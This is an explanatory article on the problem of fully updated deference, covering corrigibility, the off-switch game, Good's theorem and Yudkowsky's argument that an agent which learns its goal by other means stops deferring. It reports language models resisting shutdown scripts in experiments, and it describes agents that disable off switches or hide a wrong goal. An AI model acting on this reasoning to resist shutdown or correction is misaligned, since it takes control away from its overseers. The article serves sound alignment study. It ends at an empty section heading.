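# The problem of fully updated deference: why an agent that defers only from uncertainty may stop deferring

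## Shutdown, correction and the idea of an agent unsure of its goal

The problem of fully updated deference is an argument in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. One proposal for keeping a machine under human control is to make it unsure what humans want. It would then let humans stop it because they know something it does not. The argument concerns what such a machine does once it knows what humans want, or has learned everything it thinks worth learning.

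Deference here means letting a human decision override the machine's own choice, above all a decision to shut the machine down. Systems that make plans need special design for this because their plans can take the off switch into account, whereas an ordinary program stops when someone cuts the power.

### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to resist

In this literature, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and the agents discussed here choose the action that leads to the highest score on average. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "standard model" of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell (2022) writes in *If We Succeed* that the idea came into computing from economics and philosophy, where it had long been the definition of rational choice.

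Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot built only to play chess will resist being turned off unless its designers take special care. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarized the reasoning by saying that a robot that is off plays no chess, so one with the goal of playing good chess should stop people from turning it off. Russell's version, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", is better known and is quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

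Suppose a robot scores 10 for delivering a coffee and 0 otherwise, and expects a 20 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its average score is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If disabling the switch takes 1 point off its score for time and trouble but makes delivery certain, it scores 9, so it disables the switch. It does this even though its utility function places no value on survival, and it would let itself be destroyed if that got the coffee delivered.

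The same reasoning applies to changes to the agent's goal. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues consider an agent that maximises one utility function, U, and then discovers that its programmers had meant to give it another, U\*. The agent still maximises U after the discovery. Switching to U\* would be a bad outcome as judged by U, so the agent has a reason to prevent the switch, and possibly to hide that it has the wrong goal.

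Shutdown and correction matter mainly because people usually cannot write down the right goal. Soares and colleagues recall an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator. In one case it produced a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers, which met the task as literally stated. Russell compares the situation to a genie's three wishes, where the third always goes to undoing the first two. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent such a correction.

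Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that care which outcomes they get but not whether they tampered with a shutdown button. Given some further assumptions about rational preference, such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it has the opposite preference. Thorstad accepts most of the assumptions for the sake of argument but objects to how people use such results. An agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and showing that staying on serves one goal does not show that it serves the whole set.

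Thorstad is also cautious about experiments. In one, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen language models solved maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time, roughly as one would expect of a system with a task and no reason to welcome an interruption. But a team at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how they were to shut down, so the experiment is weak evidence of any settled tendency. Thorstad's criticism limits the fixed-goal argument without refuting it. An agent with a fixed goal does have a reason to resist shutdown, but whether it acts on that reason depends on what else it cares about.

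### What a corrigible agent would have to do

Soares and Fallenstein wrote the 2015 paper with Eliezer Yudkowsky, their colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. Such an agent must also not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

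To get something they could do mathematics with, they shrank the problem to a single shutdown button. The programmers have a first attempt at a goal, which they do not trust. They want to turn it into a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause its pressing.
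4. It has an incentive to build other agents only in so far as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues the goal the programmers gave it.

These conditions have lasted. Nayebi (2026) still restates them as the definition of corrigibility.

Conditions 2 and 3 are hard to satisfy together. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, and the programmers add a reward for shutting down when the button is pressed. If the reward is 2, the agent will give up some value to keep the button from being pressed. If the reward is 20, it will try to get the button pressed, and if it cannot reach the button, it may do something alarming enough to make the programmers press it. A method called utility indifference makes the two values exactly equal, which removes both incentives in the simplest case. But the agent then will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to ensure that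 the machines it builds also shut down when the button is pressed, which violates condition 4. Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all five conditions.

They also rejected the obvious patch, a penalty for deceiving people or blocking the button, because an agent with a reason to deceive will look for a form of deception that the penalty does not cover. They compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted an agent with no reason to resist, and ideally one that in some sense understood that it might be flawed. They added that nobody was close to formalising such an agent.

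### Expected utility and changing one's mind

One way to interpret "understanding that it might be flawed" is that the agent assigns probabilities to different goals being the right one. Seeing what this does and doesn't achieve requires a little decision theory.

Suppose a gardening robot must decide whether to cut down an old tree while its owner is away. Its goal is to do what she wants, but it is unsure what that is. Its prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before seeing any new evidence, is 0.6 that she wants the tree gone and 0.4 that she wants to keep it. Cutting the tree down scores 10 if she wants it gone and −10 if she wants to keep it, while leaving it alone scores 0 in either case. The expected utility of an action is the sum of its scores under each hypothesis, weighted by the probability of that hypothesis. For cutting, this is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Leaving the tree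 alone has an expected utility of 0, so the robot cuts it down.

Suppose there is also a garden plan in the shed. The robot thinks that an owner who wants the tree gone would have drawn a patio in its place with probability 0.8, and that an owner who wants to keep the tree would have done so with probability 0.3, perhaps because of an idea she later dropped. In a hundred such gardens, sixty owners want the tree gone, and forty-eight of their plans show a patio. Twelve of the other forty plans also show one. So if the robot finds a patio on the plan, its probability that the owner wants the tree gone should rise from 0.6 to 48/60, or 0.8. Forty plans show no patio, and twelve of those belong to owners who want the tree gone, so if the robot finds no patio, the probability should fall to 12/40, or 0.3. The new probability is the robot's posterior, and calculating it from the prior in this way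 is called Bayesian updating, or conditionalisation.

The two posteriors average out to the prior: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. The robot expects the plan to change its belief, but it cannot expect the belief to rise or fall on average, because it should already have made any such adjustment.

### Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve

Suppose instead that there is no plan, no owner to ask and no other way to find out. The robot is still uncertain, and the uncertainty makes no difference to its conduct. Cutting has an expected utility of 2, and a second robot that was *certain* that cutting was worth 2 would do exactly the same. In general, if an agent gives probability *p*ᵢ to each utility function *U*ᵢ and these probabilities can never change, then maximising expected utility is the same as maximising the single function

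*p*₁*U*₁ + *p*₂*U*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*U*ₙ.

That is a fixed goal again, so the robot has the same reason to resist shutdown as any agent with a fixed goal. Shutting down the uncertain robot would lower its expected value by 2, so it would accept a loss of up to 2 to keep its off switch out of reach. It might even agree that there is a 40 per cent chance it is about to do something terrible, but it has already included that chance in its calculation.

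(The sum also assumes that the hypotheses share a common scale. Doubling all the scores in one utility function leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, yet gives it twice the say in the average. The designer has to settle the scale somehow.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as well known that, in standard decision problems, an agent can replace uncertainty about its reward with the average reward. They point out that this depends on the agent being unable to learn anything more about its reward. Russell makes the same condition central to his case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he argues that an average objective cannot replace the uncertainty when more evidence about the true objective may come. Any deference that an agent's uncertainty produces must therefore depend on the evidence it still expects.

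### Good's theorem

The value of information is how much an agent expects to gain by learning something before it chooses. Suppose the plan is back in the shed, and the robot can look at it before deciding whether to cut the tree. With probability 0.6 the plan shows a patio, and cutting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. With probability 0.4 it shows none, and cutting has an expected utility of −4, so the robot leaves the tree alone and gets 0. Looking first therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.6, compared with 2 for cutting straight away, so the value of information is 1.6.

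The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that for free evidence this value is never negative. In the notation of Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, slightly simplified,

Σ *p*(*E*) · max *EU*(*a* | *E*) ≥ max *EU*(*a*),

where the sum runs over the possible results *E* of looking, and each maximum picks the best available action *a*. The left side is the expected utility of looking first and then choosing, the right side that of choosing now. The reason is simple. After looking, the agent can still do whatever it would have done without looking, and on average that is worth just what it was worth before. It will do something else only where the evidence makes something else better.

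Good was answering a philosopher's puzzle about why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces versions of the answer to Hosiasson's 1931 paper and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

The gain from looking at the plan can be zero. If cutting a tree the owner wants to keep lost only 1 point instead of 10, cutting would be the better choice whatever the plan showed, so looking at it would gain the robot nothing. Reading the plan a second time also gains nothing, since the robot has already taken it into account. In the original example, the robot does better not to go to the shed if the trip uses up more than 1.6 points.

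In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms spells out several conditions that the theorem's proof leaves implicit. Observing something must not ruin it, as it does in a comedy routine where Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best action given what it has learned. A prisoner who expects his captor to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes has good reason not to look. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that extra information can do harm in games between several players, where an agent's actions can shift the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about.

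When an agent has to learn its own goal, its designer can also make a mistake in how it scores its actions. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) imagines an agent split evenly between a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which function is correct. If it does not ask, it causes the deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks and scores each result by the function the answer reveals, it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it should ask, as Good's theorem suggests. But if the designer has it score its later actions by its *present* even split, the expected score for asking is only 1, which is less than 1.5. The agent therefore causes the deaths without asking, even though it is unsure of its goal.

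### Letting the agent doubt its goal

Soares and colleagues had considered uncertainty about the utility function and thought it unlikely to lead to a general understanding of corrigibility. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and expect that they can always correct it by voicing their dissatisfaction. The agent is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and has an incentive to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because the programmers made their mistake in how they told it to work out what is right, and it is not uncertain about that.

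Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley were more hopeful, and built their design around uncertainty. Russell's version has three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Without the evidence that the third principle provides, the machine would act on a probability-weighted average of the preferences it considers possible, and its uncertainty would make no further difference.

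People want an off switch because the goal they gave the machine may be wrong. A machine with a fixed goal can't take that possibility into account, because, judged by that goal, the person reaching for the switch is about to make things worse. If the machine is instead unsure of its goal and believes that the person may know better, it can treat her reaching for the switch as evidence about what the goal should be. This is the same kind of evidence as the plan in the shed, and probably much more reliable. If the owner comes home early and shouts at the robot to put down the saw, the robot has evidence that cutting the tree may be a mistake.

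## The 2016 off-switch game: why an uncertain agent defers

In 2016 Russell and his Berkeley colleagues published two mathematical models of a machine that serves an objective it does not know. One covers any task a human and a robot share when only the human knows the goal. The other applies the same idea to an off switch and is the source of the claim that an uncertain agent has a reason to defer.

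### Assistance games

The general model grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from their actions. A robot that watches a woman in her kitchen every morning can infer that she wants coffee. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) saw two problems with building a helpful robot this way. First, the robot could end up wanting coffee for itself. Second, the methods assume that the woman works as efficiently as she would alone, but someone who wants a robot to learn will do better to explain the steps, show it where she keeps the spare coffee and let it try.

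Their alternative is a game with two players, a human and a robot. It has these parts:

- a set of states the world can be in, and the probability of each next state given the present one and what both players do;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a parameter θ that describes what the human wants, and a reward function that scores states and actions according to θ;
- a prior over θ and the starting state;
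- a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less.

At the start, θ is drawn at random from the prior, and only the human sees it. At each step, both players see the state of the world, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the true θ. The robot therefore gains by learning θ, and the human gains by teaching it to the robot, although the rules include no explicit learning or teaching. This model is called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), or an assistance game.

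In one of the paper's examples, a woman and a robot make office supplies. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, then without the robot she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw her make two staples would make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. So she does best by making one of each, which loses her 0.02 at the start but shows the robot that she is almost indifferent.

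Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated teaching on a grid where some areas were worth more than others, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions. A demonstrator who did what was best for herself went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that spot's location. A demonstrator who chose her route to be informative gave the robot a better picture of the whole grid, and the robot then collected more reward.

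In the office-supplies example, the robot works alone after the human's turn, so it can't learn anything more about θ. Suppose it believes θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and ⅓. The paper proves that its best policy is then to act exactly as if θ were the average, ⅙. The robot is like the gardening robot with no plan to look at. This matters little in the example, because the robot has no off switch.

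Assistance games are hard to solve, but easier than most games in which players have different information, because the robot's current belief about θ contains everything it needs from the past. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the human's full information to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. Their method also allows for humans who do not act rationally.

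### The moves and payoffs

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cut the assistance game down to a single decision. The robot has one action in mind, such as booking a hotel room. The action has some utility *U* for the human, which may be positive or negative. She knows what *U* is, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

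1. It can act at once, bypassing the human. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
2. It can tell the human what it would like to do and wait. She then either switches it off or lets it go ahead.
3. It can switch itself off.

Switching off counts as zero, so *U* measures how much better or worse the action is than doing nothing. Both players receive the same payoffs:

| The robot's move | If the human would switch it off | If the human would let it go ahead |
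|---|---|---|
| Act | *U* | *U* |
| Wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, lets the robot switch itself off to rule out a trivial solution, in which the robot's goal is in effect to be off and it waits for the human only because she alone can turn it off. He also specifies that the human takes a turn before the game begins, giving the robot some information about what she wants. The robot's uncertainty about *U* is what remains after that turn.

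The robot gains by deferring only if the human's choice depends on *U*. Suppose she let the robot act with a fixed probability *p*, whatever the action was worth to her. Waiting would then have *p* times the expected utility of acting, which is never more than the better of acting immediately and switching off. The robot would therefore gain nothing by leaving the choice to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the results of Soares and colleagues, who could at best make an agent indifferent to its off switch.

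*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) emphasises that the game describes any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human. The mathematics is the same whether or not the situation involves an off switch.

### A rational human

The robot's incentive to defer, written Δ, is the expected utility of waiting minus that of the better of its other two moves. If π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets an action of utility *U* go ahead, then

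Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0},

where E stands for the expected value according to the robot's belief. A rational human in this game lets the action go ahead if *U* is zero or more and switches the robot off otherwise. Waiting then gives the robot *U* whenever *U* is positive and 0 whenever it is negative.

How much this gains depends on what the robot would have done without her. If E[*U*] is positive, it would have acted. It would have collected the same benefit from the good cases, but it would also have suffered the loss in the bad ones, so what it gains by waiting is the loss it avoids. If E[*U*] is negative, it would have switched itself off, and what it gains by waiting is the benefit from the good cases it would have missed. In either situation Δ is the smaller of the two amounts:

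Δ = min{Pr(*U* > 0) · E[*U* | *U* > 0], Pr(*U* < 0) · E[−*U* | *U* < 0]}.

Neither amount can be negative, so with a rational human the robot never does worse by waiting. If it gives some probability to *U* being positive and some to its being negative, both amounts are greater than zero and waiting is strictly best. This is Theorem 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reasoning as exactly analogous to Good's theorem, where the free evidence is the human's decision, which indicates whether *U* is positive or negative.

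The result avoids the difficulty Soares and colleagues had in balancing one incentive against another. A robot with a positive Δ has no reason to disable the switch or to press it itself, because it expects to do better by leaving the choice to the human. But the game is much simpler than the original problem. The robot cannot influence which button the human presses, so the theorem does not cover whether it would try to manipulate her. Neth raises the related worry that a robot's proposal might change the human's preferences, and that the robot might then have an incentive to give her preferences that are easier to satisfy.

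### Two hotel bookings

Neth retells an example from Russell's 2019 book. Rob, a robot assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. The average is 10, so if Rob can only book or do nothing, it books.

If Rob asks first, Alice approves the booking when it is worth something to her, which has a probability of 0.6, and its average value to her is then 30. She refuses with probability 0.4 and gets 0. The expected utility of asking is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, compared with 10 for booking straight away, so Δ is 8. Δ also equals the expected loss that Rob avoids by asking, since the bad cases have a probability of 0.4 and an average loss of 20, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

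In Neth's second case, Rob is more confident that Alice will like the hotel. Its belief is now uniform between −10 and 90. The expected utility of booking straight away is 40, and that of asking first is 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 0 = 40.5. Rob still asks, but Δ has fallen to 0.5.

Both ranges are 100 wide, so Rob knows the booking's value no more precisely than before, but it is surer that the value is positive. Alice is a quarter as likely to refuse, and the average loss that a refusal would prevent is also a quarter of what it was, so Δ is one sixteenth as large. If the range ran from 0 to 100, Rob would still know very little about how much Alice would enjoy the hotel, but Δ would be zero because no answer she could rationally give would change what Rob did.

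The game assumes that waiting for a reply does not lower the expected payoff. Suppose instead that the hotel might sell out while Rob waits, which lowers the expected payoff of asking by 1 point. Rob still asks when Δ is 8, but it books without asking when Δ is 0.5. A positive Δ therefore guarantees deference only if waiting causes no loss.

### How the incentive shrinks

Rob can also become more certain by narrowing the range. Suppose that its belief follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The standard deviation measures how spread out the belief is, and about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean. With a rational human, the incentive to defer is

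Δ = σ · φ(μ/σ) − |μ| · Φ(−|μ|/σ),

where φ(*x*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *x* and Φ(*x*) is the share of the area under it to the left of *x*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ for several means and show that it falls to zero as σ does. The values in this table are a calculation made here from the formula, for a mean of 10.

| Standard deviation σ | Probability that the human switches the robot off | Δ |
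|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% | 3.96 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.04 |
| 2.5 | 0.003% | 0.00002 |

Throughout the table, the robot's best guess is that the action is worth 10. Δ shrinks by a factor of nearly 5 when σ falls from 20 to 10, about 20 when σ falls from 10 to 5, and more than 2,000 when σ falls from 5 to 2.5. Δ falls so steeply because the human helps only when *U* is negative. As the belief narrows around 10, negative values become very unlikely, and those that remain possible are mostly close to zero, so the human's veto would prevent little harm.

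Theorem 1 still holds in every row, and even the robot in the last row prefers to wait. But almost any loss from waiting, or a very small chance of human error, would outweigh a Δ of 0.00002.

### An agent that is certain

Corollary 1 of the paper covers a robot that has no uncertainty at all about *U*. If it knows that *U* is positive, acting gets it *U* for certain. Waiting gets it *U* only if the human lets it go ahead. If it knows that *U* is negative, it can switch itself off and get 0, whereas waiting gets it 0 only if she stops it. So

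Δ = −*U* · (1 − π(*U*)) if *U* is positive, and
Δ = *U* · π(*U*) if *U* is negative.

(The conference paper prints the two cases the wrong way round; Hadfield-Menell has them right in his dissertation.)

Neither expression can be greater than zero. With a rational human both equal zero, because she makes the same decision the robot would have made, so the robot is indifferent between waiting for her and acting. If there is any chance that she will get the decision wrong, the robot does better without her. Suppose Rob knows that a hotel is worth 10 to Alice and that she hits the wrong button one time in twenty. Asking her is worth 9.5, so Rob books the hotel without asking.

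Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not find this surprising. A robot with precise knowledge of *U* knows what it is supposed to do, so if it thinks the human might make a mistake, it should serve her by preventing the mistake, even if that means overriding her. But a robot that is certain and wrong about *U* reasons in the same way.

Knowing what someone wants is not enough to know *U*, because *U* also depends on facts about the world. "The Off-Switch Game" points out that a robot with perfect knowledge of a human's utility function could still lack an important fact that the human knows. For example, Rob might know everything about Alice's taste in hotels but not know that she has cancelled her trip. It would then have reason to let her stop the booking, as long as it thought she might know something like this. If it has ruled out that possibility too, it is certain of *U*, and Corollary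 1 applies.

### A human who sometimes errs

Real people make mistakes, and the paper illustrates the problem with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely, and the toddler is a poor judge of how well the car is driving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

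To model a less extreme case, they assume that the human is *noisily rational*, meaning that she makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. The probability that she lets an action go ahead is

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)),

where β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 5, for example, she lets an action worth 1 go ahead 55 per cent of the time, an action worth 10 go ahead 88 per cent of the time, and an action worth 30 go ahead more than 99 per cent of the time. As β approaches zero she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit she approaches a coin toss.

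If the robot's belief is normal, Theorem 2 splits the incentive to defer into two terms:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · Pr(*C*).

*C*, for "correction", is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the robot would otherwise have acted, she corrects it by switching it off. If it would otherwise have switched itself off, she corrects it by letting it go ahead. The term |μ| · Pr(*C*) is the average utility that would be lost through these corrections if they were unrelated to *U*. It rises with the size of the robot's estimate and with the probability that the human overrules the robot.

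The other term, σ² · E[π′(*U*)], is the benefit of her knowing what she wants. The slope π′(*U*) is how quickly she becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. If she decides by coin toss, the slope is zero everywhere, and with a mean of 10 the robot loses 5 by waiting. If she responds to *U*, the slope is positive and is multiplied by the variance σ², so the benefit depends on how uncertain the robot still is about *U*.

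The proof uses a property of the normal distribution: for any smooth function *f*, E[*U* · *f*(*U*)] = μ · E[*f*(*U*)] + σ² · E[*f*′(*U*)]. Replacing *f* with π and subtracting the value of the robot's best move without the human gives the theorem. A rational human switches abruptly from refusal to approval at *U* = 0, so only the robot's belief near zero affects the benefit term, σ² · E[π′(*U*)]. That term becomes σ · φ(μ/σ), which gives the formula behind the table above. At a standard deviation of 10, the benefit term is 2.42 and the cost term is 1.59, which leaves 0.83.

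The robot defers when the benefit of deferring is greater than the loss. If the loss is greater, it acts when μ is positive and switches itself off when μ is negative. When μ is zero, there is no loss because the robot has no preference for the human to overrule, so it gains by consulting anyone whose choices are even slightly better than random. If the human tended to stop good actions and allow bad ones, the benefit would be negative and the robot would do better not to defer. In other cases, whether it defers depends on μ, σ and β. Later work has studied how much human error a robot will tolerate before it stops deferring.

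### The cost of exaggerated uncertainty

Since Δ grows with σ, a designer might try to secure deference by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game with a population of customers. An action's value varies from customer to customer, and each customer gives the robot a noisy signal of what the action is worth to her. The designer can have the robot treat the signal as noisier than it is, so the robot learns less from it and stays more uncertain.

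The robot's incentive to wait rose, as the theorems predict. But the average utility the robot produced was highest when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and fell as the designer exaggerated the noise further. Utility fell faster when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The hotel example shows how this can happen. Suppose Rob can propose only one of two hotels. One is worth 30 to Alice and the other −20, and her past bookings point to the right one 90 per cent of the time. If Rob trusts this record, booking its best guess outright is worth 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 20 = 25 and proposing it is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, so Δ is 2. If the designer makes Rob ignore the record, Rob has to choose at random. By its own estimate, booking is then worth 5 and proposing is worth 15. Δ rises to 10, but Alice gets 15 on average instead of 27. If there were ten hotels and only one suited her, Rob would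 get her an average of 3 by ignoring the record, compared with 27 by trusting it.

The human can veto a bad proposal, but vetoing it does not produce a good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, so designers should represent the agent's uncertainty accurately. If they do, σ depends on the evidence the agent has seen, and they cannot keep it large just to keep Δ large.

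### Other ways to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn more about *U* only by waiting for the human. In the paper's conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. They write that a robot with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it can from those sources and then decide whether to act.

Suppose Alice has reviewed hotels she has stayed in, and Rob could work out from the reviews exactly what the expensive hotel is worth to her. With the original belief, uniform between −40 and 60, asking her is worth 18. If Rob reads the reviews instead of asking her, and books the hotel only if she would like it, it also gets 0.6 × 30 = 18. Rob is just as uncertain at the start as in Russell's example, but now gains nothing by asking her. If she takes time to answer, or sometimes hits the wrong button, Rob does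 better to disable the switch and read the reviews.

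## The original argument that such an agent stops deferring

A robot that can read Alice's reviews does not need her answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a general argument from this kind of case in *Problem of fully updated deference*, the article that gave the problem its name. It appeared on Arbital, a website of collaboratively written explanations, mostly of mathematics, which Yudkowsky used to describe open problems in AI alignment. Arbital's index summarizes the article in one line as "Why moral uncertainty doesn't stop an AI from defending its off-switch," where moral uncertainty means uncertainty about which utility function is the right one.

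The article has no date, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites it as undated. But Yudkowsky describes the state of one research question "as of 2017", so he probably wrote or revised that passage in 2017, soon after the off-switch game appeared. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, presents the article as his institute's response to Russell's group at Berkeley. That explains only part of its origin, since the difficulty first came up, according to a footnote, in the analysis of "historical-fact shutdown", a possible alternative to the utility indifference method.

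### The case for shutting down

When people try to switch off a machine, they usually think they gave it the wrong utility function and that they can correct the mistake but the machine can't. Yudkowsky asks whether the machine could want to shut down for the same reason. It would at least need to be able to represent the idea that its utility function is a wrong guess.

He therefore gives the agent a meta-utility function, a rule that says which utility function is correct in each possible world. Armstrong had described agents of this kind in 2015, with a probability distribution over values that changes as information comes in. The gardening robot is an example. Its rule says that cutting down the tree is good in worlds where the owner wants it gone and bad in worlds where she wants to keep it, so learning about the owner changes what the robot tries to do. (Yudkowsky writes the meta-utility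 function as Δ*U*. It is *M* below, because Δ already stands for the incentive to defer.)

In Arbital's example, the agent considers exactly three utility functions, *U*₁, *U*₂ and *U*₃, and gives each a probability of ⅓. Yudkowsky assumes that no single outcome is close to the best for all three. In symbols, for every outcome *o* that the agent can bring about, there is some *i* for which

*U*ᵢ(*o*) ≪ max *U*ᵢ,

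where ≪ means "is far below" and max *U*ᵢ is the highest score by *U*ᵢ that the agent can reach. He also assumes that people know which function is correct, at least in the sense that they act accordingly. In worlds where *U*ᵢ is correct, people left to themselves pursue some goal *V*ᵢ, and the best result they can reach, *v*ᵢ, scores fairly well by *U*ᵢ.

Suppose the agent comes to favour *U*₁ and starts to pursue it, and then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. If *U*₁ were correct, they would have no reason to stop it. So the agent rules out *U*₁ and gives *U*₂ and *U*₃ a probability of ½ each. It can choose among five policies:

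- π₁: continue to optimise *U*₁;
- π₂: switch to optimising *U*₂;
- π₃: switch to optimising *U*₃;
- π₄: optimise the average of *U*₂ and *U*₃;
- π₅: shut down and let people pursue whatever goal they have.

(Here π labels a policy. In the off-switch game, it stood for the probability that the human allows an action.)

The agent now scores every policy by the average of *U*₂ and *U*₃. As π₄ aims directly at that average, none of the three policies listed before it can do better, and only shutting down remains as a rival. If *u*ₘ is the outcome the agent would reach by optimising the average, it prefers to shut down whenever

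½ *U*₂(*u*ₘ) + ½ *U*₃(*u*ₘ) < ½ *U*₂(*v*₂) + ½ *U*₃(*v*₃).

On the left, the agent has to choose one outcome for both hypotheses, while on the right, people know which hypothesis is correct and bring about *v*₂ if it is *U*₂ and *v*₃ if it is *U*₃. The agent may therefore defer even if it thinks people are much less capable than itself. For example, if its best compromise scores 0.4 under either hypothesis and people would reach 0.6, it shuts down, even if it could have reached 1 had it known which hypothesis was true.

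Yudkowsky points out that this fails when a good compromise exists. If *U*₂ counts paperclips and *U*₃ counts staples, the agent can fill half the universe with each, and people are unlikely to do better on average. Compromises get worse as the agent considers more possible utility functions. With ten kinds of stationery, an even split gives each a tenth of the universe, so people who filled a fifth of it with the right kind would do twice as well. A realistic agent would consider a very wide range of utility functions, which favours shutting down.

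Thorstad uses similar reasoning in a model where a person can ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. The request makes the agent more confident that carrying on could lead to a catastrophe, especially if the person can say how worried she is. Many agents that would otherwise have preferred to stay on would then prefer to shut down. Thorstad compares them to a dog that wants to eat something it has found in the street but drops it when told to.

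### The policy of learning first

Yudkowsky then adds a sixth policy, π₆, in which the agent avoids shutdown, gathers as much evidence as it can about which utility function is correct, and then optimises accordingly.

The agent had reason to shut down because people could aim at the right utility function while it had to compromise. Once it has identified that function, it no longer has to compromise. If it learns that *U*₂ is correct, it can bring about *u*₂, its own best outcome by that function. As long as it can do whatever people can do, *U*₂(*u*₂) is at least as high as *U*₂(*v*₂), and for a much more capable agent it is far higher. The same holds for *U*₃. So if learning is complete and loses no utility, π₆ is never worse than shutting down.

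In the off-switch game, Good's theorem gave the robot a reason to defer because the human's decision was free evidence. Here the agent can get evidence about what people want without giving them the decision, so by the same theorem it has a reason to stay on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this limit of their model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture", meaning that it depends on what other sources the agent can learn from.

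Seeing the programmers walk to the button need not make the agent stop. The agent takes the walk into account by ruling out *U*₁, but optimising according to its updated beliefs then looks like a good idea again. Yudkowsky calls this the fundamental obstacle. For any observation meant to make the agent distrust its own judgement, one has to ask why the agent would not update on it and then trust the updated judgement.

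This also limits Thorstad's argument. In Thorstad's model, the agent can prevent the button from being pressed, leave it alone, or press it itself. A request to shut down makes staying on look dangerous. The model has no separate option of preventing the shutdown, finding out what worries people and then choosing a new plan. A request is good evidence that the agent's present plan is dangerous, but weaker evidence that any plan it could make after investigating would be too.

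### A worked example

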